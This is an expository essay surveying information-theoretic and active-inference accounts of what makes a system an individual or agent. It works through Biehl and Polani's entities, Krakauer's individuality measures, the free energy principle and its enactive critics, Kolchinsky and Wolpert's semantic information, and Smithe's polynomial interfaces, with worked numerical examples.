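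| Score of the division | Parts |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | Agent, light and empty cell together |
| 1 bit | Agent; light with empty cell |
| 1 bit | Agent with empty cell; light |
| 1 bit | Agent with light; empty cell |
| 2 bits | Agent; light; empty cell |

At higher scores, the agent itself is divided into parts. Biehl and colleagues found the same features in their own small examples: several divisions can tie at one level, entities can overlap, and one entity can appear at more than one level. They compare such levels to animals and their cells, which are both entities. Counting both the part and the whole as entities is reasonable for a cell inside an animal, but less so for an agent joined to a traffic light.

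### Action and perception without fixed variables

Because a Markov chain's transition matrix already fixes its dynamics, Biehl and Polani define action by comparing histories. An entity acts at time $t$ if another entity could have occupied the same variables at that time, in the same environment, and been different at time $t+1$. Since the environment at time $t$ is the same in both cases, an observer there could not tell which entity is present or predict the difference.

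Biehl and Polani call this a *value action* if the two entities occupy the same variables at $t+1$ but have different values, and an *extent action* if they occupy different variables. Suppose one of the agent's 20 bits determines whether it steps left or right at a green light. Stepping left is then an extent action, because an agent with the opposite bit would have stepped right under the same light. A textbook agent always has the same variables, so it can perform only value actions.

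This concept of action is very broad. A stone that could have been another colour acts at every step just by keeping its colour. Biehl and Polani do not require actions to have a purpose. They expect that a definition of goals would exclude some unwanted cases, but they do not provide one.

To define perception, they hold the entity's past fixed and consider every environment it could now be in. Two environments count as the same perception if they give the same probabilities for the entity's next step. The agent has one perception for a green light and another for a red one. If it also stepped left at an amber light, amber and green would be the same perception. For the glider, empty space and the extra live cell on the left are the same perception, because its next step is the same in both cases. Perception in this sense covers every effect of the environment on the entity, including damage.

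Biehl and Polani's definition gives unique perceptions only if two entities with the same past cannot both occur in one history and then differ. The agent and the agent with an empty cell overlap and break this condition, because both begin as the same bits in the middle cell. A modeller can still choose a set of mutually exclusive entities, but the perceptions then depend on that choice.

### Information carried into the future

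Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They allow individuality to come in degrees and individuals to contain other individuals. Their method begins with a provisional division of the world into a system $S$ and an environment $E$. The two together carry a certain amount of information about the system's next state $S'$, which we can split in two ways:

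$$\begin{aligned} I(S'; S, E) &= I(S'; S) + I(S'; E \mid S) \\ &= I(S'; E) + I(S'; S \mid E). \end{aligned}$$

The first line attributes to the system everything that its present state predicts, and to the environment only what it adds. The second line starts with the environment instead, so the system gets only what it adds to the environment's prediction.

Krakauer and colleagues get three measures from these terms. *Organismal individuality*, $A^* = I(S';S)$, should be high for an organism that has inherited or learned information about its environment. *Colonial individuality*, $A = I(S';S \mid E)$, should be high for microbes and other systems that regulate themselves through continual interaction with the environment. *Environmental determination*, $nC = I(S';E \mid S)$, is high when the environment shapes the system, as when temperature differences create a vortex in a fluid.

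Four systems with a single bit show how the measures differ:

| What the system does at each step | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own bit, which is unrelated to the environment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps its own bit, which always matches the environment's | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies an environment that is random at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips its bit whenever a random environment is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

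The last row is the XOR case. An earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives it as the standard example of a system and environment that are informative only in combination. Suppose a lamp has a button that someone presses at random half the time. Knowing only whether the lamp is on now doesn't help us predict whether it will be on next. But if we know whether someone is pressing the button, the lamp's present state determines its next one, so $A$ is 1 bit.

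In the 2020 paper's main example, a parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the system depends on the combination of its own state and the environment's. If the environment is random and nothing else affects the system, $A$ is about 0.47 bits when $\gamma$ is 1 and almost 1 bit when $\gamma$ is 5, while $A^*$ stays at zero.

The lamp thus gets the highest colonial score that one bit allows, even though it regulates nothing. The organismal measure has a similar weakness. Suppose a device copies its environment, and the environment keeps its state 98% of the time. The device's present state then predicts its next one well, and $A^*$ is about 0.86 bits. Krakauer and colleagues interpret such a result as adaptation to the environment, but a thermometer would get the same score. They acknowledge that a full account also needs a mechanism that corrects errors and preserves the individual.

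Environmental determination is almost the same quantity as Critch's infiltration. Critch treats it as a failure of the boundary, but Krakauer and colleagues treat it partly as a sign of another kind of individual. They can therefore count a vortex as an individual even if its surroundings largely determine what it does.

### Where should the individual stop?

Krakauer and colleagues propose finding an individual's limits by adding variables to the system and checking whether its score rises. But neither $A^*$ nor $A$ can fall as the system grows. Two unrelated binary variables that each keep their value have an $A^*$ of 1 bit separately and 2 bits together, so the pair scores as a better individual than either variable alone. Krakauer and colleagues concede that precise boundaries would require a penalty on size, which they do not specify.

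*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies their theory to groups of species in model ecosystems. It counts a group as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts and adding any other species makes the prediction worse. The second condition needs a score that can fall as the group grows, so $A^*$ and $A$ cannot be used for it without adjustment.

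Biehl and colleagues raise a different objection. The scores are averages over all histories, so the division between system and environment has to be the same in every history. The division can change from one step to the next, which allows for metabolism and planned movement, but it cannot depend on whether the light was green. Krakauer and colleagues could avoid this restriction by choosing variables that follow the agent, but they would then need another way to find those variables.

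Both approaches also require a lot of computation. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are $2^n - 2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into a system and an environment, which is about a million for 20 variables. Biehl's criterion requires more, because it considers divisions into any number of parts. Four steps of a glider's live cells contain 20 values, which can be divided in about 52 trillion ways. Checking all of these divisions tests only one candidate pattern, and a five-step history of a 10-by-10 grid contains more than $10^{150}$ candidates. Biehl and colleagues lacked the computing power to test real gliders. When two gliders collide and one emerges, their criterion could in principle determine whether one glider absorbed the other or a new one formed, but they have not shown that it does.

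Whether a pattern counts as an entity depends on how we describe the world, and more computing power would not change that. In Biehl's two-step example, we could record the first bit and whether the second matches it, instead of both bits. The history "1, then 1" becomes "1, then a match". Its parts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and their product equals the probability of the whole history, 0.4. The integration is therefore zero, and the pattern no longer counts as an entity.

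$A^*$ also depends on the time scale. If a bit keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step, its $A^*$ is 0.53 bits from one step to the next but only 0.008 bits over ten steps. Krakauer and colleagues hope that searching for individuals will reveal the right variables and time scales, but because $A^*$ changes with the time scale, we can't use it to choose one without a further rule.

### Telling twins apart

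Measures based on probability can also merge things that never interact. In the earlier example of two copies of a program in sealed boxes, suppose both copies hold the same 20 random bits. The contents of each box make the contents of the other more probable, so together the boxes form one of Biehl's entities, with an integration of 20 bits. Each box's future can also be predicted from either its own state or its twin's.

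Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, separates such copies by changing one and seeing what happens to the other. He works with cellular automata, which are grids like the Game of Life, and measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A region transmits to a later one if a short program can locate the later region and, for at least three-quarters of the possible changes to the first region, identify the change from the later region's contents. Two identical gliders that never meet don't transmit to each other, because changing one has no effect on the other.

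Doubrovinski also traces individuals through a series of regions whose contents change by only a few bits per step, even if they eventually change completely. This continuity is not enough by itself, because if the starting object is simple, a short program can reconstruct the whole history, and a series of empty regions can then count as the object's continuation. The test of what happens after a change excludes such cases, since an empty region elsewhere does not carry forward the effects of the change.

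His framework allows individuals to divide and merge. In one automaton, a cell's next state depends on whether an odd number of its neighbours are on. He proves that a square region with sides of $q$ cells becomes four separate individuals by step $q$. However, no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program. Researchers can therefore prove such results for particular rules, but can only approximate the measure when they search for individuals in data.

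## Does active inference explain how a system keeps its boundary?

Biehl's and Doubrovinski's criteria can track an individual whose parts change, but they do not explain what keeps it together. Active inference offers an explanation. According to this theory, a living system predicts what it will sense, corrects its predictions when they are wrong, and acts to make its sensations match them. Both the corrections and the actions reduce the same quantity, *variational free energy*.

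### An upper bound on surprise

Suppose a lizard spends half its time in the sun and half in the shade, and its skin reads either hot or cool. Its skin reads hot 90% of the time in the sun and 20% of the time in the shade, so the probability of a hot reading is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$.

The *surprise* of a reading $s$ is $-\ln p(s)$. It measures how improbable the reading is under a model, not a feeling of surprise. A hot reading has a surprise of about 0.60 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

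By Bayes' rule, the probability that a lizard with a hot reading is in the sun is $0.45/0.55$, or about 82%. This is the *posterior*, the correct belief given the reading. Calculating it requires $p(s)$, which is a sum over every possible cause. The sum is easy with two causes, but 30 yes-or-no causes have more than a billion combinations. Bruineberg and colleagues explain that the exact sum is rarely feasible in realistic problems, so statisticians approximate it.

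One method starts with any belief $q$, which is a probability distribution over the causes $\eta$, and calculates its variational free energy:

$$F = \sum_\eta q(\eta)\,\ln\frac{q(\eta)}{p(\eta, s)}.$$

The model gives the joint probability $p(\eta,s)$ directly. Since $p(\eta,s) = p(\eta \mid s)\,p(s)$, the logarithm splits into two parts:

$$F = \underbrace{\sum_\eta q(\eta)\,\ln\frac{q(\eta)}{p(\eta \mid s)}}_{\text{gap between belief and posterior}} \; \underbrace{-\,\ln p(s)}_{\text{surprise}}.$$

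The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the belief equals the posterior. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise. For a hot reading, the values in nats are:

| Belief that the lizard is in the sun | Gap | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 82% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Adjusting the belief until free energy stops falling gives the posterior without calculating $p(s)$. Active inference treats perception as this kind of adjustment.

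Free energy also equals a belief's *complexity* plus its *inaccuracy*. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the model's starting assumption, before the reading, and inaccuracy is how badly the belief predicts the reading. Moving the belief from 50% to 82% raises complexity from zero to 0.22 nats but lowers inaccuracy from 0.86 to 0.38 nats.

### Changing the reading

Changing beliefs cannot bring the free energy of a hot reading below 0.60 nats, but an action can lower free energy by replacing a reading with one that is more probable under the model. In the model above, a cool reading has a higher surprise, 0.80 nats, so this lizard would reduce its surprise by looking for heat.

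Now suppose a lizard's model gives only a 5% probability to being in the sun. A hot reading then has a surprise of 1.45 nats, and a cool one 0.27. If the lizard gets a hot reading and does not change its belief, its free energy is 1.53 nats. Perception can raise its belief that it is in the sun to 19%, but this lowers free energy only to 1.45 nats. If the lizard instead keeps expecting shade and makes that prediction come true by moving until its skin reads cool, free energy falls to 0.33 nats.

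*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* compares such behaviour to a thermostat. For actions whose results lie in the future, it uses a related quantity, *expected free energy*:

$$G = \text{expected surprise of sensations} - \text{expected information about their causes}.$$

The surprise here is relative to the sensations the agent characteristically has, which serve as its preferences. The second term favours exploration. For example, if the first lizard has no idea whether it is in the sun, a skin reading gives it an average of 0.28 nats of information. If two plans lead to equally preferred sensations and only one includes such a reading, that plan has the lower expected free energy.

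Minimising free energy helps a lizard survive only if its model already assigns high probability to the conditions it needs. If the model assigned high probability to fatal heat instead, the lizard would reduce its surprise by staying in the sun until it died. Natural selection could explain why lizards have suitable models, but then a large part of the explanation comes from selection.

### From persistence to "as if" inference

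The free energy principle extends this account from lizards to any persisting system with a Markov blanket. *Path integrals* derives its version in five steps, most of which need an assumption.

1. Begin with something that exists, in the sense that it has characteristic states or ways of moving. This assumes that it persists.
2. Divide the world's variables according to Friston's four equations, with independent noise. The paths of the inside and the outside are then independent given the path of the blanket. This assumes the boundary, and also that the equations do not change during the period in question.
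3. For every path of the blanket, find the most likely internal path and the probabilities of the external paths. Assume that each of these internal paths goes with only one set of external probabilities. We can then read the internal path as a belief about the outside.
4. Calculate the free energy of this belief. The belief equals the posterior by definition, so the gap is zero and free energy equals surprise. It follows that the most likely internal path minimises free energy.
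5. Assume that random disturbances to the system's own variables are negligible. Its sensory path then determines what it does, and we can describe its actions as minimising free energy too.

The assumption in step 3 can fail. A simple thermostat keeps its heater on whether the room is at 5°C or 15°C, although the weather is probably much colder in the first case. Because the switch is in the same state in both cases, it cannot represent a different belief about the weather in each. For nonlinear systems, *Path integrals* argues that many possible relations between blanket and inside have the required property. This is a reason to expect the property, but it does not show that any particular system has it.

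In the lizard example, an even belief was wrong by 0.26 nats, and some process had to correct it. But in the general argument the belief is correct by definition, so step 4 does not identify any process that finds or corrects beliefs. *Path integrals* accordingly says only that internal dynamics look "as if" they infer external ones.

Step 1 contains the most important assumption for the upkeep of a boundary. The conclusion is that a system that persists will look as if it minimises free energy, not that it persists because it does so. Friston, Parr and colleagues themselves call the principle a "somewhat tautological description of self-organisation" in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025).

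They argue that such a description can still be useful in reverse. An engineer can specify the states that an agent should stay in, write them into its model as expectations, and calculate the actions that minimise expected free energy. Friston and colleagues apply this to a small arcade game. Their program learns a model of the game by keeping transitions that belong to closed loops through rewarded states and removing those that lead to punished ones. They reason that there are many more ways of being dead than alive, so they treat punishments as limits on the states an agent can ever occupy.

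Active inference can explain how an agent stays within chosen limits. But the agent's boundary is not at risk in the arcade game, because the paddle does not wear out and losing a point does not destroy the program that controls the paddle.

### Rocks, clocks and thermostats

A rock also persists and has a surface, and it seems to meet Critch's formal condition for a system that preserves its boundary. If the free energy principle applies to a rock in the same way as to a lizard, it cannot by itself explain what is special about how the lizard maintains its boundary.

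*Path integrals* tries to separate inert things from agents by sorting "particles", its word for things of any size that have an inside and a blanket. An *inert* particle has no active variables, so its inside cannot influence its blanket, and no outside observer could tell whether the inside represents anything. The paper therefore restricts its claims about inference to *active* particles, and argues that this avoids attributing minds to all matter.

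However, a rock may not be inert in this sense, because heat flows out of its core as well as into it. We can count the rock's outermost layer as sensory and the layer beneath as active. The air directly affects only the outermost layer, and the core directly affects only the layer beneath, so the rock fits the four equations and has active variables.

*Path integrals* also defines *conservative* particles, which are active particles whose own variables have negligible random disturbances. The paper suggests that all large objects might qualify, because small disturbances average out. If a rock qualifies, and its core also meets the condition in step 3, the theory describes it as seeking preferred temperatures and gathering information about the air. This may be a harmless way to talk about heat flow, but it does not distinguish agents from other objects.

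The category closest to agents is the *strange* particle, a conservative particle whose actions affect its inside only indirectly, through what it senses. A person's brain, for example, learns where the arm has moved from signals sent by the eyes, skin and muscles. The inside then has to infer what the system has done, as well as what is happening outside. *Path integrals* proposes that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

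A rock is not a strange particle under the division above, because heat passes directly from its active layer to its core. A thermostat does have the causal structure of a strange particle, because its heater affects the controller only by warming the room, which the thermometer then measures. But the thermostat does nothing to preserve its own casing, so a system can have this structure without maintaining itself.

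Defenders of the principle have also distinguished *mere* active inference from *adaptive* active inference, in which a system can change how it is coupled to its surroundings. A lizard does this when it moves out of the sun. The principle also applies to coupled pendulums, such as two clocks that hang from the same beam and fall into step, but this is mere active inference because the clocks cannot loosen their connection to the beam.

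This distinction excludes rocks and clocks, and is closer to what people mean by agency. But an automatic window blind that closes in bright light also changes its coupling to the sun. Also, the lizard differs from the clocks because it can change a coupling, not because it minimises free energy.

### Systems that make their own parts

Maturana and Varela explained the boundaries of living systems by *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually regenerates itself and marks itself off as a distinct unit. A cell's chemistry, for example, makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react.

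This idea influenced the *enactive approach*, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Its proponents add that living processes are *precarious*, meaning they would run down without the rest of the network. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) argue from this perspective that the free energy principle, as then formulated, is in tension with both autopoiesis and the enactive approach.

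Di Paolo and colleagues think supporters of active inference confuse autopoiesis with persistence. A crystal that forms in a solution organises itself, has a definite shape and lasts, but it is not autopoietic because, once formed, it does not keep regenerating the processes that produced it. Supporters have described any system as autopoietic if its own dynamics preserve its stationary distribution. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that such a system needs no regeneration, because its Markov blanket is assumed to exist. They add that Friston himself recognised in 2013 that something more is needed to distinguish an organism from a petrified stone.

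A description of how a boundary persists can miss whether it is precarious, meaning that it would decay without upkeep. Suppose that a cell's membrane has 100 pieces, and that every hour a tenth of them fall off and the cell makes ten replacements. Another membrane has 100 plastic pieces that never fall off. An observer who counts the pieces every hour gets the same result for both, but only the cell's membrane is precarious. If something stops the chemistry inside the cell, its membrane will have about 35 pieces left after ten hours, while the plastic one will still have 100.

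A model based on the four equations can include some of this by treating the membrane's thickness as a sensory variable and the repair work as an active one. If the cell's model predicts 100 pieces and the cell senses 90, making ten more will reduce its surprise. Active inference can therefore describe how a cell regulates repairs, provided the cell already has the machinery to make them.

A boundary that fails altogether is harder to describe with the equations. In them, the outside cannot directly affect the inside in any state the system could reach. But when a membrane bursts, molecules from outside reach the interior directly. A model that includes this event does not fit the equations unless the modeller reclassifies the variables. If the modeller uses the equations only while the membrane is intact, the boundary cannot fail in the model, so the model cannot explain what stops it from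 failing. Nave's objection that living things continually destroy and regenerate their own boundaries is strongest in this case.

Di Paolo and colleagues also doubt that blankets describe living boundaries, even while the blankets hold. Gravity and ionising radiation affect the inside of a body without passing through its senses, and water crosses a cell membrane by osmosis. Weightlessness makes an astronaut's body less dense directly, not by giving it information. Organisms deal with many such influences afterwards, for example by developing a fever after an infection. Some of the processes that distinguish an organism from its surroundings, such as its immune defences, take place deep inside it.

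This objection depends partly on how one defines "inside". If radiation strikes a molecule in the middle of a cell, a modeller can call that molecule a sensory variable. The blanket then no longer resembles a surface, but the mathematical definition doesn't require it to. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that different definitions might resolve the disagreement, so they call it a challenge to the free energy principle and use the word "incompatibility" only for their objection about history.

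### Steady states and life histories

A stationary distribution does not change over time, but according to Di Paolo and colleagues, living things regularly change the rules by which they operate. They acquire habits, grow new structures and learn to use tools, and these changes alter both the relevant variables and the relations between them. An organism also has to change course whenever its current one would lead to its death. Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that a theory which requires a steady state is incompatible with the enactive account of life.

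Di Paolo and colleagues consider the reply that an entire life is one steady state, within which the organism moves between several temporary patterns. This might work for someone who alternates between routine activities, but not for someone who learns to drive, because a stationary distribution would already have to include driving at its usual frequency. They also consider the reply that organisms are in a steady state only some of the time, and object that a general theory of life should also explain what happens during the transitions.

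The path-based versions of the free energy principle, including those in *On Bayesian Mechanics* and *Path integrals*, meet part of this objection because they do not assume a steady state. A system that never repeats itself can still have a least surprising path.

*Path integrals* still assumes that the functions in the four equations stay the same over the period it describes. To allow for learning, it relies on a separation of timescales, in which beliefs about the present change quickly and the functions change slowly. This is reasonable for a lizard that gradually gets used to a new climate, but less so for a person who suddenly loses a limb or a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly, since describing the butterfly requires different variables.

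Friston and colleagues' 2025 paper combines paths with a condition closer to the original one. They say their description applies most naturally to agents that keep returning close to states they have occupied before. This suits daily rhythms and a player who has to keep returning a ball. It also suits a family of butterflies, which returns to the caterpillar stage every generation, though an individual butterfly never does.

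Friston and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has established a comparable description for some important classes of open systems, including certain reaction–diffusion systems, in which substances react as they spread. Flames are reaction–diffusion systems, but Friston and colleagues don't say whether the exception covers them. The exception makes the principle's scope narrower than the claim that it applies to anything that persists. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can follow a flame's boundary, but it doesn't provide the missing derivation.

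Other supporters accept that the principle is too broad and want to narrow it with enactive ideas. They would count a system as alive or as having a mind only if it is also autonomous, meaning that its processes sustain one another and regulate their exchanges with the environment. This seems the most promising reply, but it adds self-maintenance as a condition rather than deriving it from free energy.

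Bruineberg and colleagues point out that new versions of the theory often introduce concepts to which earlier criticisms no longer apply. The move to paths, for example, drops the steady state and so addresses a criticism about stationarity. It leaves a separate objection unanswered, because it does not show how a system produces the boundary that every version starts from.

### Scrambling what a system knows

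Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a more direct test of what a system depends on to maintain itself. They scramble the system's information about its environment and measure how much worse it survives. They call information that affects survival *semantic*, or meaningful.

Their method begins with a system $X$ and an environment $Y$, whose starting states have some joint distribution $p(x_0, y_0)$. To remove all the information that each has about the other, they replace this distribution with

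$$\hat p(x_0, y_0) = p(x_0)\,p(y_0).$$

The same system states and environment states occur as often as before, but they no longer go together. Both versions then run under the same dynamics until a later time $\tau$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as a general measure of survival. Entropy, written $S$, is the number of bits of uncertainty about the system's state. It tends to be high for things that have disintegrated, because a thing's parts can be in disorder in far more ways than they can form a working whole. The *value of information* is the increase in final entropy caused by the scrambling:

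$$\Delta V = S(\hat p_{X_\tau}) - S(p_{X_\tau}).$$

Suppose that food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an animal knows which. If it finds the food, it ends in one particular living state; otherwise it dies and ends in one of 1,024 equally likely states of decay. With this information, it always finds the food, so its final entropy is zero. If the information is scrambled, it finds the food half the time, and its final entropy is $1 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 6$ bits. The animal's one bit of information therefore has a value of 6 bits, the amount by which scrambling raises its final entropy. If the animal instead always walked away from where it knew the food to be, it would always die, with a final entropy of 10 bits. Scrambling would reduce this to 6 bits, so the information would have a value of −4 bits.

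Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the idea to a rock, a hurricane and a bird that hides food. Swapping rocks between fields barely changes their chance of being intact a year later. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air barely changes its condition an hour later. But birds moved to random forests cannot find the food they hid, and more of them die within the year. The value of information is low for the rock and the hurricane and high for the bird. This test separates the rock from a living thing without classifying any variables as sensory or active.

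### How much of the information matters?

A system may have a lot of information about its environment that makes no difference to its survival. To find the information that does, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble information selectively. They group some states of the environment together, so that the system can no longer distinguish between them, and check whether its survival changes. The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits the system can keep without changing its survival.

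In their simulation, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and moves towards it. It can eat the food from one place away. Knowing the food's exact location takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. But if the food is in one of the three central places, the agent can eat it immediately and gains nothing from knowing which. It only needs to distinguish the far left, the centre and the far right, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. This takes about 1.37 bits, so about 59% of its information matters.

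Scrambling all the information increases the agent's entropy after five steps by about 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this benefit of information with the minimum energy needed to acquire it. In another example, one bit specifies which of two places contains a hamburger that holds a million joules. Without that bit, a system loses half a million joules on average. At room temperature, that much energy could in principle remove about $10^{26}$ bits of entropy, while the minimum energy needed to acquire one bit of information could remove only one.

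Unlike free energy, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure counts only the distinctions that affect survival. Under the free energy principle, a belief covers everything that the inside represents about the outside, including which of the three central places contains the food.

The scrambling described so far affects only the information a system has at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble information that the system acquires later, such as a bacterium's measurements of where food is more concentrated. They measure this flow of information at each step with the quantity that Krakauer and colleagues call environmental determination. This quantity alone does not show whether the environment's influence is harmful, useful or irrelevant, but scrambling the information does, because it shows whether the system survives better, worse or equally well without it.

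### What the test leaves out

Low entropy is an imperfect measure of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while turning into something else. A dead system can also have low entropy. If death always left an animal in the same frozen state, a population of dead animals would have zero entropy, the same as a population of survivors.

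One alternative is to measure the probability that the system stays in a *viable* state, from which it can continue to maintain itself. This requires listing the viable states, which is extremely difficult even for a bacterium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of survival, though they hope it may be possible to derive one from the dynamics of the system and its environment.

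The scientist also chooses the timescale, the starting distribution and the division between system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest finding agents by searching for the choices that give the highest scores. This would have the same problem as Krakauer and colleagues' measures. Two animals that each find their own food have a combined value of information of 12 bits, so the pair scores higher than either animal alone. Dividing by the number of bits they know gives 6 for both the pair and each animal, which does not favour the single animal either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the choice of score to future work.

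The division also stays the same throughout each run, though they mention growing systems as a reason to let it change. A fixed list of parts cannot represent how a bird's stored food is part of the environment while it is hidden and part of the bird after the bird eats it.

Upkeep can also depend on things other than information about the environment. A cell in a uniform broth may keep rebuilding its membrane without any information about its surroundings, because every part of the broth is the same. Scrambling would then have no effect, and the cell would score zero, like the plastic membrane. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat a large amount of semantic information as necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient. The cell in the broth suggests that a large amount may not always be necessary, at least over short periods.

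They also mention a variant that would suit this case, scrambling the information that parts of a system have about one another. Suppose the cell makes new pieces of membrane only where old ones have fallen off. If we scrambled the relation between damage and repairs, pieces would pile up in some places and holes would remain in others. The plastic membrane makes no repairs, so the same intervention would leave it unchanged.

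## How can an agent change what it senses and controls?

A person who gets on a bicycle can steer, brake and feel the road through the saddle, and loses these abilities on getting off. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) points out that active inference has no standard way to model such a person. Smithe proposes a version of the theory in which an agent can change its *interface*, the set of outputs it can give and inputs it can receive.

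Most models in active inference fix the possible actions and observations from start to finish. A modeller can work around this in several ways. They could include pedalling in the pedestrian's list of actions but give it no effect until the person is in the saddle. They could stop the model when the person mounts and start a different one. Or they could treat the bicycle as part of the environment throughout, so that the person's only actions are muscle movements, which is one answer to Sutton and Barto's question about the driver. Each can work, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another.

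### Inputs that depend on outputs

The simplest interface is a pair of sets, the outputs $O$ and the inputs $I$. A machine with this interface has a set $S$ of internal states and two functions:

$$S \to O, \qquad S \times I \to S.$$

The first gives the machine's output in each state, and the second gives its next state for each input. Smithe defines interfaces so that nothing can affect the machine except through its inputs. He describes them as generalising Markov blankets, but he assumes the separation that a test of conditional independence would check.

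A fixed pair of sets does not suit a person who closes their eyes, because what they can see depends on what their eyelids are doing. Smithe therefore uses *polynomial interfaces*, in which the possible inputs depend on the current output. Suppose that a person with open eyes can receive four different images, and a person with closed eyes only darkness. The interface is then

$$y^4 + y.$$

Each term stands for one output, and its exponent is the number of inputs possible with that output. In *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), Smithe treats an output as the system's configuration, such as the position of an eyelid, so it need not be a signal.

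The letter $y$ marks the place of the machine's next state. If the machine has three states, we have to specify for each one whether the eyes are open or closed and which state follows each possible input. There are $3^4 = 81$ ways to do this with open eyes and 3 with closed eyes. The total, 84, is the value of the polynomial when $y$ is 3. In general, a polynomial interface has the form

$$p = \sum_i y^{p[i]},$$

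where $i$ runs over the possible outputs and $p[i]$ is the set of inputs possible with output $i$.

A fixed interface with the same two outputs, $2y^4$, would allow four possible images whether the eyes are open or closed. A machine with this interface could imitate closed eyes by ignoring the image whenever its eyes are shut. The variable interface therefore doesn't make new behaviour possible here, but it has the advantage of tracking which inputs make sense at which times.

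### Wiring and rewiring

In *Poly*, David Spivak (2020) used polynomials to describe how machines connect. He starts with a plant, such as a car or a power station, and a controller that steers it. The room and its thermostat are arranged the same way, with the room as the plant and the thermostat as the controller. Suppose the weather, the room temperature and the heater each have two possible values. The room outputs its temperature and receives one of four combinations of weather and heater state, so its interface is $2y^4$. The thermostat outputs the heater's state and receives the temperature, so its interface is $2y^2$.

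Without any connection, the two systems have four joint outputs and eight joint inputs, or $4y^8$. A *wiring* turns them into a single system. It sends the temperature to the thermostat and the outside world, sends the heater's state to the room, and takes the weather from outside. The combined system has the interface $2y^2$, with the temperature as its output and the weather as its input. The heater's state no longer appears in the interface because it goes only to the room.

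This wiring never changes, but many real wirings do. Spivak's examples are a material whose bonds break under too much force, a company that changes its supplier, and a person who assembles a machine and so decides how its parts connect. To represent such cases, he and Smithe use systems whose outputs are wirings.

Suppose a bicycle outputs whether it is steady or wobbling, and its only input is whether someone pushes the pedals, so its interface is $2y^2$. If nothing else exists, a wiring has to determine the bicycle's input from its output, and there are four such wirings: always push, never push, push only when the bicycle is steady, or push only when it wobbles. A rider can be a system with the interface $4y^2$, which outputs one of these wirings at each step and receives the bicycle's condition as input. The rider can change the connection during a run by outputting a different wiring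 at the next step.

### From pedestrian to cyclist

Each of Smithe's agents consists of a model that predicts how the world will respond and a controller that chooses actions. The interface belongs to the model, so its outputs are observations and its inputs are actions. Each term of the polynomial now stands for an observation, and its exponent is the number of actions available to an agent that makes that observation.

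Suppose a person on foot can make two observations and choose among three actions (walk, stop or mount a bicycle). Once riding, the person can make four other observations and choose among five actions (pedal, brake, turn left, turn right or dismount). The interface is $2y^3 + 4y^5$. At each step, the controller outputs a rule that assigns an available action to every observation, and there are $3^2 \times 5^4 = 5{,}625$ such rules. If all eight actions were always available, there would be $8^6 = 262{,}144$ rules, and about 98% of them would include an impossible action, such as braking on foot. Smithe hopes software could check an agent's plans against its interface before the agent acts.

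What the person observes limits what they can do, but the controller must handle all six observations after any action. If the person closes their eyes, the model can predict darkness, but the interface still lists every image as a possible observation.

The interface $2y^3 + 4y^5$ also includes riding from the start, so it describes someone who can already ride. For agents that learn, Smithe sketches a *meta-agent*, whose actions change a model and its interface. It could add or remove states, or replace one interface with another. He suggests that by minimising free energy, it might find the structure that best explains its observations.

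Smithe allows a change only if it is compatible with the old model, meaning that making the change and then taking a step must give the same result as taking the step and then making the change. Suppose a pedestrian's model has no riding states, and a change adds them. In the old model, every action on foot leads to another state on foot. The same must be true in the new model, so no action on foot can lead to riding. Smithe does not say what else would connect walking to riding.

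Smithe presented this work in progress as an extended abstract and promised a full paper soon, but the paper does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. The abstract's appendices define models and controllers with polynomial interfaces, an extension that his earlier *Polynomial Life* (2022) left out, but they contain no simulations and no worked model of the cyclist. Smithe's definition of an agent specifies only what kind of inputs and outputs the controller has. It does not require the controller to reduce free energy, so a controller that chose actions at random and never learned would also qualify.

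### One life, many blankets

Smithe's mathematics leaves open whether the pedestrian and the cyclist are the same agent. Clark discusses this question in a reply to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who places the mind's boundary at the sensory receptors for incoming signals and mainly at the spinal cord for outgoing ones. Hohwy regards an agent as a model that keeps finding evidence for its own existence by staying in the conditions it expects.

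Clark objects that a caterpillar does not stay in the conditions it expects. It crawls, eats leaves and cannot mate, and then it becomes a butterfly that flies, drinks nectar and mates. No single Markov blanket lasts through this change. By Hohwy's standard the caterpillar seems to have failed, but the change is part of how the insect survives, perhaps because the young and the adults do not compete for food. Clark concludes that the agent is the whole life cycle, a process that builds and rebuilds its own boundaries.

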